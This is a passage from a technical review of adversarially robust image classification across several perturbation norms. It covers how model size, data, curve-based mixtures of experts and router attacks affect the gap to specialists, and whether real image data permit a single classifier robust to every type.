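Adding L1 to the penalty lowered L-infinity accuracy by about 3 to 11 points on three of the four datasets. Neither masking nor loose bounds can cause these losses, but the choice of penalty weights or the small size of the networks could. The networks had only two convolutional layers, followed by 100 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 65.4% to 53.0%. On traffic signs, the network trained for both norms was more robust to L-infinity changes than the one trained for L-infinity alone.

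## Whether larger models and more data close the gap

The certified networks that lost L-infinity accuracy to joint training had only two convolutional layers, and most of the adversarial training results come from a ResNet-18 and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Larger networks might remove the loss if small ones lack the capacity for both kinds of robustness. More data should help if a network has the capacity but learns robustness that holds only on its training images. A single set of weights may also be poorly suited to both kinds, in which case a network that applies different weights to different inputs would do better.

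### Perfect accuracy on the training pictures

Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks were large enough to reach 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but they fell several points short of the specialists on test pictures. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that robustness to several perturbation types widens the gap between training and test accuracy, and they suspect memorisation.

This result counts against the idea that the networks were too small, but doesn't rule it out. A network may be large enough to memorise 50,000 pictures and still be too small to represent a rule that works on all pictures.

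A conflict in the data would also let a model be robust to both attacks on its training examples but not on new inputs. In the toy distribution with 400 weak features, two random inputs typically lie about 28 apart in L2 distance. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.2 moves an input by at most about 4, and an L1 attack with a budget of 2 moves it by at most 2. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example therefore gets every training example right under both attacks. On new inputs, Theorem 1 still limits its average accuracy across the two attacks to 50%, however many examples it has stored.

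More data should shrink the gap if poor generalisation causes it, but not if a conflict in the data does. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, robust test accuracy fell when the attacks covered L1, L2 and L-infinity together, but rose again with more training images or a stronger signal relative to the noise. However, more data also helps models trained against a single attack type, so this result doesn't show that the gap shrinks.

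### Two network sizes trained from scratch

Croce and Hein provide the best-matched comparison of model sizes. They trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10, which has more than three times as many weights, against each norm separately (the specialists) and with five joint methods. The two numbers in a wide ResNet's name are its depth and the factor by which its layers are widened. In the table, the union gap is the distance in percentage points to the weakest specialist's accuracy, and the average gap is the distance to the specialists' mean accuracy over the three norms.

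| Training | Union gap, ResNet-18 | Union gap, WideResNet-28-10 | Average gap, ResNet-18 | Average gap, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg strategy | 8.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Random sampling | 7.7 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Extreme-norm | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| MSD | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Max strategy | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The larger network raised union accuracy by 3.0 to 5.3 points, depending on the method, but it also raised the weakest specialist's accuracy by 3.9 points. The union gap shrank for the two methods where it was largest and grew slightly for the two where it was smallest. The average gap grew for all five methods. Most of these changes are close to the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that accuracy rose overall and the gap stayed about the same.

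The ResNet-18 trained for 80 epochs and the wide network for only 30, with a different loss, but within each size the specialists and the joint models used the same training recipe. If lack of capacity caused most of the gap, a network three times the size should have reduced it noticeably.

### Fine-tuning much larger networks

Results for extreme-norm fine-tuning, which attacks each batch under either L1 or L-infinity, cover a wider range of model sizes. The table shows accuracy in per cent after three epochs of fine-tuning L-infinity specialists. The last column gives Jiang and Singh's results for RAMP on the same starting networks, except for the ResNet-18, which is their own. The ResNet-18 figure comes from their comparison of starting networks and is slightly below the 43.1% given earlier. "Extra pictures" means that training also used images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set.

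| Network | Extra pictures | L-infinity before | L-infinity after | L1 after | Union after | Union with RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 48.1 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 50.9 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | No | 56.6 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, older recipe | Yes | 59.1 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 52.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, newer recipe | Yes | 62.9 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
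| WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 65.6 | 54.3 | 58.3 | 51.2 | 53.3 |

From the smallest network to the largest, union accuracy rose by 9.0 points, while the L-infinity specialist's own accuracy rose by 17.5. The gap between them grew from 5.9 to 14.4 points, so on these figures the trade-off gets worse with scale.

Short fine-tuning probably causes part of that growth. The WideResNet-28-10 specialist trained with the newer recipe is 3.8 points more accurate under L-infinity than the other, but three epochs of RAMP bring both to almost the same union accuracy. Those three epochs don't cover all 500,000 extra images that Croce and Hein used. On the ResNet-18, extending fine-tuning from 3 to 15 epochs raised union accuracy from 41.2% to 43.2%, and a longer run might help the largest network more.

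The L1 results are less exposed to this problem, because the largest L1 specialist also came from three epochs of fine-tuning. It reached 70.2% under L1, 11.9 points above the joint model of the same size, compared with a gap of 10.8 points for the ResNet-18. The specialist still had the advantage of training on L1 in every batch, but these results show no sign that the loss in L1 robustness shrinks with scale.

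Extra data seems to have raised union accuracy more than extra size did. With RAMP, the WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra images and the newer recipe scored 6.0 points higher than the larger WideResNet-34-20 trained without extra images. Replacing the WideResNet-28-10 with the WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.4 points. In Jiang and Singh's tests, RAMP beat extreme-norm fine-tuning by 1.7 points on both the ResNet-50 and the WideResNet-70-16, although they say it helps more as networks get larger.

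### Architectures on ImageNet

Croce and Hein also compared architectures on ImageNet, where L1 is the hardest norm at their budgets. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are small vision transformers. They took networks trained only against L-infinity attacks and fine-tuned each for one epoch, either against L1 alone or with the extreme-norm method. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | L-infinity before | L-infinity after joint tuning | L1 after L1 tuning | L1 after joint tuning | Union after joint tuning |
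|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 28.4 | 26.7 |

The union gap to the L1 specialist is 5.7 points for the ResNet-50, 6.5 for DeiT-S and 7.2 for XCiT-S. In each case the joint model reaches 78% or 79% of the L1 specialist's accuracy, so the better architectures improve both models by about the same proportion.

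Architecture can still affect how much a network loses under its original norm. The DeiT-S lost 3.4 points under L-infinity during joint tuning, while a second ResNet-50 from the same research group lost 7.5, though the two started with almost equal L-infinity robustness. The DeiT-S began with far more L2 robustness, which may have made joint tuning easier.

The training method also matters at this scale. On XCiT-S, Jiang and Singh measured a union accuracy of 23.4% for extreme-norm tuning and 29.1% for RAMP. Most of that gain came from trading robustness under the other norms for robustness under L1, the hardest of the three. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points under L1 but fell by 2.4 under L-infinity and 1.6 under L2, so the mean rose by less than a point.

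### Very large models trained against L-infinity

The largest adversarial training runs use only L-infinity attacks. They show how well robustness transfers to other norms at scale, but they don't measure how much robustness to each norm is lost when a model is trained against several at once.

Small design changes can improve robustness to attacks not used in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks. Both normally cut the image into patches and process each patch in a single step. Replacing that step with a short stack of convolutions improved robustness to L-infinity attacks, and even more so to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not included in training. The modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to L-infinity attacks, and the modified transformer transferred best to unseen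 attacks.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion images. To reduce computation, they did most of the training with images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and single-step attacks, followed by a short final stage with full-size images and three-step attacks. The model reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It was also more accurate than the best earlier models trained against L-infinity attacks, by 14.2 points under L2 attacks and 12.9 under L1 attacks.

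More L-infinity robustness therefore doesn't have to mean less L1 robustness. But the L1 budget was 75, less than a third of the 255 that Croce and Hein used, and nobody trained an L1 specialist of the same size for comparison. On CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of 12, scale barely improved transfer to L1. The WideResNet-70-16 L-infinity specialist scored 17.5 points higher than the ResNet-18 one under L-infinity, but only 0.4 points higher under L1.

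L1 is still the weak point in newer evaluations. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Their worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points below their L-infinity accuracy, and L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to L-infinity-trained models. Joint training changes which norm is weak. In Scionis and colleagues' rankings, which cover all budgets, a CIFAR-10 model trained on the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity came near the top under L1 but only 15th under L-infinity. Those rankings mix networks of different sizes, so we can't tell from them how much L-infinity robustness was lost to joint training itself.

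In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet by using a larger model and more generated images. That single figure doesn't show whether a model of that size trained on several perturbation types at once would match models trained on each type alone. Research on joint training has often used small networks, and Jin and colleagues set their 2026 records with a ResNet-18.

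### Curves between specialists

If a single set of weights is the wrong form for the model, combining specialists may work better than training one model as a compromise. A model soup, the weighted average of specialists described earlier, is still a single set of weights. Croce and colleagues' best soup had lower union accuracy than joint training.

Robust mode connectivity replaces the straight line between two specialists with a curve. *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) uses a quadratic Bézier curve from an L1 specialist with weights θ₁ to an L-infinity specialist with weights θ∞:

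$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\,\theta_\infty,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The specialists stay fixed, and training adjusts only ω, which bends the curve. For each batch, the method picks a random t, attacks the network at that point with multi steepest descent (MSD), and updates ω to lower the loss. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in the L1 specialist, 0.6 in the other specialist, and 1.0 in ω. Halfway along the curve the weight is 0.70, while a plain average of the specialists would give 0.40. The bend lets the path avoid regions where the averaged network would perform badly.

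Every point on the trained curve is a complete network. On CIFAR-100, networks near each end were most robust to attacks under that end's norm, while L2 robustness peaked at two points in between. An earlier method, ERMC, deploys a single network from such a curve, so it still trades off robustness between norms.

### Routing inputs to experts

Robust CurveMoE combines several networks from the curve into a mixture of experts. Some layers exist in several versions, taken from those networks, and a small router picks which version to use for each input.

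1. Sample networks along the curve and discard any whose accuracy under its weakest norm is more than two points below the best sampled network's.
2. From the rest, select the best network for unaltered pictures and the best for each of the three norms.
3. Find the three layers that respond most strongly to attacks, and keep all four networks' versions of those layers as experts. All inputs share the remaining layers.
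4. Give each of the three layers its own router, then fine-tune the experts and routers together on unaltered and attacked pictures.

The table compares the results, in per cent, for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes.

| Data and method | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.7 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 24.9 | 15.2 |
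| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.7 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 17.4 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 19.7 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.9 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.2 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.6 | 42.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 39.7 |

Union accuracy is 2.4 and 2.1 points above the better baseline. Accuracy also rises under every norm and on unmodified images, so the method doesn't simply trade robustness under one norm for robustness under another. This fits the idea that a single set of weights is poorly suited to the task.

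But the extra experts also add weights, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network of the same total size. Using experts in five layers instead of three raised union accuracy to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on ImageNet-100. Seven layers gave slightly lower accuracy than five. The results don't include the specialists' accuracies, so they don't show how much of the gap remains.

### Attacks on the router

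The router is part of the classifier, so an attacker can try to fool it too. An L-infinity attacker wants the router to choose the L1 expert, which is less robust to dense noise. *Robust CurveMoE* tests this with an L-infinity attack that pushes the router towards the L1 expert while raising that expert's classification loss.

Under this attack, accuracy was 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, compared with 19.7% and 42.0% under the standard L-infinity attack, so the standard test overstates the model's robustness. If the steering attack stays within the usual budget, true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 can't exceed 14.6%, which is below both baselines' figures. The baselines have no router to attack, though other new attacks might lower their figures too.

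More specialised experts make the problem worse. The table shows the effect of raising the limit in step 1 from two points to ten, which admits networks that are weaker under their worst norm.

| Data | Limit (points) | Standard L-infinity attack | Attack that steers the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.3 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.5 | 15.7 |

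With the looser limit, the model looks more robust in the standard test but is much easier to fool by steering. Experts have to be fairly robust to every norm to be safe, which brings back much of the compromise that routing is meant to avoid.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies varies network size and data separately while training both specialists and joint models at every point. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) offer a template for such an experiment in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training, relating robustness on CIFAR-10 to model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic images. The laws cover L-infinity perturbations, against which the best accuracy at the time was just over 70%.

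An extension to several norms would train an L1 specialist, an L-infinity specialist and a joint model at each of several network sizes and dataset sizes. The budgets, the recipe and the test attacks would stay the same throughout, and every model would train until its robust accuracy stopped improving. Repeated runs would be necessary because many of the differences between methods are only a point or two. One could then fit the average gap with a formula such as

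$$\text{gap}(N,D)=g+a\,N^{-\alpha}+b\,D^{-\beta}$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and g is the gap that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Suppose each tenfold increase in data, with very large networks, takes the gap from 6 points to 5, then 4.5, then 4.25. The improvements halve each time, so g is about 4. If the gap went from 6 to 3 to 1.5 instead, g would be close to zero.

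Training time is a serious obstacle. In Croce and Hein's experiments, one epoch of adversarial training with extra images took over 10,000 seconds for a WideResNet-70-16, compared with about 160 seconds for a ResNet-18 without them. At that speed, training a single WideResNet-70-16 for 80 epochs would take more than nine days.

If small networks lack capacity, the joint models should have lower robust accuracy than the specialists even on the training images, and the gap should shrink as N grows. If the problem is generalisation, all the models should fit their training images, and the gap should shrink as D grows. Testing whether the model's form matters would require adding routed networks with the same number of weights and attacking their routers as well. A gap that levels off well above zero for both ordinary and routed networks would point to a conflict in the data at those budgets,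 or to a weakness that all the training methods share.

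## Whether one classifier robust to every type exists for real images

Tramèr and Boneh caution that the distribution in their impossibility proofs is much simpler than that of real images. Such proofs need not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suspect that current models learn superficial statistics of images that share some properties with the simpler distribution. If so, networks could show the same trade-off between perturbation types even if a classifier with better features would avoid it.

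### When two images conflict

Let N(x) be the set of all pictures that an attacker can make from image x using any one of the allowed perturbation types. For a finite set of images, a classifier with no union error exists if and only if N(x) and N(x′) do not overlap for any two images x and x′ of different classes.

1. Suppose N(x) and N(x′) both contain a picture z. The classifier gives z a single label, which is wrong for either x or x′. An attacker who turns that image into z succeeds.
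2. Suppose no such overlap exists. A classifier can then give every picture in N(x) the label of x without contradiction, and label all other pictures arbitrarily. It is right under every allowed attack.

With L1 and L-infinity budgets, two images can meet in three ways. Two L-infinity changes can make them identical if no pixel value differs by more than 2ε∞, and two L1 changes can do so if the differences add up to at most 2ε₁. In a mixed conflict, an L-infinity change to one image and an L1 change to the other produce the same picture. The L-infinity attacker can close up to ε∞ of the difference in every pixel at no extra cost. The L1 attacker has to close the rest, which is |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| − ε∞ where that is positive and zero elsewhere. The images therefore conflict if

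$$\sum_i \max\big(|x_i-x'_i|-\epsilon_\infty,\;0\big)\;\le\;\epsilon_1$$

The meeting point's value at each pixel lies between those of the two original images, so it is always a valid image. For noise and rotation, a mixed conflict exists if some permitted rotation of one image is within ε∞ of the other at every pixel.

Take image A with pixels (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and image B with pixels (0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), and budgets of 0.1 for L-infinity and 0.3 for L1. The largest difference is 0.4, which is more than 2ε∞ = 0.2, so L-infinity changes alone cannot make the images meet. The differences add up to 0.7, which is more than 2ε₁ = 0.6, so L1 changes alone cannot either. A perfect specialist therefore exists for each norm. But the sum in the formula is 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0, exactly the L1 budget, so the images have a mixed conflict. Because the formula treats both images alike, they meet at two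 points:

| Meeting point | Change to A | Change to B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | L-infinity | L1 |
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | L1 | L-infinity |

If the classifier labels the upper point A, it fails on B under L1. If it labels that point B, it fails on A under L-infinity. The lower point likewise causes one failure, so the classifier can be right in at most two of the four combinations of image and attack. Its average robust accuracy on the pair is therefore at most 50%, as on the toy distribution. A data conflict on real images would consist of many such pairs. About 9% of the images would have to belong to such pairs to lower average accuracy by the 4.5 points that Tramèr and Boneh's best joint model lost on CIFAR-10.

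### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance between images of different classes in datasets including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The minimum distance for SVHN excludes three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

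| Data | L-infinity budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds twice the budget, so L-infinity changes alone cause no conflict. This holds on MNIST even at the larger budget of 0.3 that Tramèr and Boneh used.

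Yang and colleagues also proved that if whole classes, not just samples from them, are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under all changes of size up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, which works because an input moved by up to r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. The classifier's scores change gradually around the data, because they are distances to the classes divided by r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy comes from training methods, not from the data.

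Their measurements don't establish whether one classifier can be robust in several norms at once. A large L-infinity distance guarantees only that at least one pixel value differs a great deal, and a change that large to a single value can still be small in L1 distance. Images A and B above are twice as far apart as L-infinity robustness requires, yet they have a mixed conflict.

### The lowest possible error

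When some images conflict, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to compute the fewest errors a classifier can make on two classes. The method links every two images of different classes that an attacker can make identical, then finds the largest set of linked pairs in which no image appears twice. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each of these pairs, and some classifier fails on exactly one image per pair and no others. With 2,000 images per class and 400 such pairs, the lowest possible error is 400 out of 4,000, or 10%.

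They applied this to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks. Adversarial training stopped converging at L2 budgets above 3.8, 4.8 and 1.5 respectively. But the CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated, meaning an attacker needed a much larger budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Training therefore failed at the smallest budget on the dataset that allowed the most robustness.

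Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the method to more classes, where three images can conflict in two ways. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that answers at random can be right half the time on each. If the attacker can make all three identical, the best possible average is one third. Their method finds the lowest possible error by maximising the average probability of a correct answer, while keeping the sum of these probabilities to at most 1 for any group of images that can all be made identical.

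On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), a wide ResNet trained with TRADES had an error of about 60% at an L2 budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Larger networks helped only slightly, and only at small budgets. On all ten classes, the best certified models had errors of 60% at a budget of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0, while the lowest possible error was zero at both. The lowest possible error is for a classifier that may memorise the training images, so part of the ten-class gap reflects the difficulty of classifying new images. That difficulty cannot explain the three-class result, which Dai and colleagues interpret as a failure to fit the training data.

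*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also uses matching to find the lowest possible error under a given attack. No one seems to have published this calculation for a union of perturbation sets, but the method allows it because the sets N(x) can have any shape. One would only need to add links for the mixed conflicts.

The L2 result for CIFAR-10 nevertheless answers much of the question. Zero error at an L2 budget of 2.0 means that no two training images of different classes are within an L2 distance of 4.0 of each other. At the usual budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 12 for L1, the two images in a mixed conflict can be at most 3.90 apart in L2 distance. The farthest such pair differs by the full range in 12 colour values, by 0.41 in one more, and by 8/255 in the remaining 3,059. If the published zero is not rounded, the CIFAR-10 training set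 contains no mixed conflicts at these budgets.

At an L1 budget of 12, L1 changes to two images of different classes could still produce the same image, but only if the originals differed by an average of 2/255 or less per colour value. The L1 specialist would also fail on at least one image in such a pair, so the pair would not create a trade-off. At Tramèr and Boneh's smaller budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and 2000/255 for L1, the same argument rules out all three kinds of conflict. A classifier with 100% union accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images therefore exists at those budgets, which is consistent with their joint models reaching 100% training accuracy.

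The argument fails for MNIST at budgets of 0.3 and 10, because two digits with a mixed conflict can be up to 9.1 apart, but the published result of zero again covers only distances up to 4.0.

### Budgets that change the correct label

The test above assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can be false on MNIST, and that robust models can then be wrong because they keep the same answer when the correct label has changed. One example is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It withstands L-infinity noise well, but rounding can make a picture of a one and a picture of a four identical.

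Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built such pictures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each test digit, they searched the training images of other classes, slightly rotated and shifted, for the closest match. They then changed the digit towards that match within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

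| Change to the digit | Share of digits with a new label (%) |
|---|---|
| About 26 pixels on average, any amount | 55 |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21 |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37 |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88 |

One model they tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, the match rate was 12%. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the wrong label for many of these pictures. Training networks against larger budgets also made their labels match people's less often on such examples.

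This affects the benchmark for joint training on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with these people would change its answer on about 21% of digits, so its robust accuracy could be at most about 79%. Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity specialist reached 91.1%, so some of its measured robustness is undesirable, and a joint model that loses that part has lost nothing useful. But the joint models' L-infinity accuracies, 76.7% and 71.7%, are below even that 79% limit. The 21% estimate also comes from only 100 digits, which gives it a sampling error of about 4 points.

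Combining perturbation types can expose the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against rotations and shifts with L-infinity noise added on top. Robust accuracy fell as the noise budget grew. On pictures altered enough to change their true label, the networks agreed with people more often than networks trained against noise alone, but less often than an undefended network. A model trained without rotations can rely on features that predict the label only because the dataset is tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an eight in MNIST and survives noise of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an eight.

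At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, this is less of a concern. The label-changing L-infinity examples that Tramèr and colleagues cite for CIFAR-10 use 25/255 or 32/255, at least three times the usual 8/255, and an L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn only four black pixels white. On ImageNet, they cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, far above the usual budget of 2. They argue that any dataset with small objects has this problem in some form, because a small change can cover the object.

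### From known images to new ones

The absence of conflicts in a finite dataset is weak evidence about new images. A sample from the toy distribution with 400 weak features also passes the test easily, even though no classifier can do well on new inputs from that distribution under both attacks. It passes because the sum in the mixed-conflict formula is about 380 for a typical pair of inputs from different classes, while the L1 budget is only 2. The CIFAR-10 training set could pass for the same reason.

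Distances from test images to training images don't remove this doubt. New toy inputs are also far from every training example of the other class, but they are just as far from those of their own class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They argue that close images of different classes must be rare because none appear in the test sets, but no close pairs appear in the toy data either.

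The classifier in their proof needs the distance to each complete class, including images nobody has collected. Using the distance to the nearest training image instead gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which loses the guarantee. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how an image can be far from all other classes and still be closer to one of them than to any known example of its own. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the training examples cover each class densely enough. The number of examples required depends on how many independent ways images within a class can vary, not on the number of pixels. Nobody knows the required number for photographs well enough to say whether 50,000 is close to enough.

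Learning theory gives sample costs for a different setting, in which one chooses a family of classifiers in advance. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) allow the perturbation set to be any set at all, so a union of several types counts as one set and needs no separate theorem. Their bound uses the family's VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way, and a related quantity v*, the dual VC dimension. If some classifier in the family has no error under attack, then the number of training examples that suffices for an error of at most τ with probability 1 − δ is

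$$m = O\!\left(\frac{v\,v^*}{\tau}\log\frac{v\,v^*}{\tau}+\frac1\tau\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

The perturbation set doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for L-infinity noise alone as for L-infinity noise, L1 changes and rotations together. Adding types can even make learning easier. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, the only sensible classifiers give every input the same label, and one training example is enough to choose between them. However, even the best achievable accuracy is poor in that case.

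When each input has at most k altered versions, the main term of another bound by Montasser and colleagues grows roughly with log k, whereas an earlier bound grew with k log k. If a defender adds 775 other changes to the 775 rotations and shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' grid, log k rises by about 10%, but k log k more than doubles.

These guarantees require a learner that can combine classifiers. Montasser and colleagues train many classifiers from the family on small subsets of the data and choose them so that, for every permitted version of every training example, more than half are right. A majority vote is then right on the whole training set, and it depends on only a small number of training examples, which limits its error on new inputs. A learner that must output a single member of the family can fail however much data it has, even if a perfectly robust member exists and the VC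 dimension is 1. Ordinary adversarial training outputs a single network, so it has no such guarantee. However, the theorem about single-member learners concerns a specially constructed family and doesn't show that neural networks fail this way.

The dual VC dimension can be exponential in the VC dimension v, which makes the 2019 bound very large in the worst case. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proves a bound that is linear in v. Even a linear bound requires far too many samples to guarantee anything for image classifiers, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect robustness to several types to need much more data than robustness to one, but we can't use it to determine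 whether the available data are enough.

### Human vision

People recognise a truck in a photograph that is slightly grainy, has a few bright specks or is slightly tilted. This suggests that a single classifier can handle all three kinds of change, and it is the most direct evidence that photographs differ from the toy distribution. On that distribution, an L-infinity attack would fool even an ideal observer who didn't know about it, whereas faint noise on a photograph of a truck doesn't make it look like a frog to a person.

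Part of this argument is circular, because people's judgements also define the correct label. If noise makes people read a three as a five, Tramèr and colleagues treat the label as changed, so by their standard people can't be fooled. People's stable answers show that the budget is small enough to preserve the label. A robust classifier requires this, but the answers don't show which pixel features a network could use.

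The evidence also depends on the dataset. In the study, all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered MNIST digits, but their answers were not stable at the L-infinity budgets researchers use for MNIST. Human vision is therefore not proof that perfect robust accuracy on the original labels is desirable at those budgets. The argument is stronger for CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255 and 12, but it rests more on everyday experience than on measurement. Tramèr and colleagues tested people only on digits, and attackers can't compute gradients through a person to find the worst change.

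People have also seen far more than the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR-10's training set, and they see objects move and turn. Their ability is evidence that a broadly robust classifier for photographs exists, but not that one can be learned from CIFAR-10. A direct test would repeat the handmade attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures, let editors use either L-infinity or L1 changes within the usual budgets, and count how often people's labels change.
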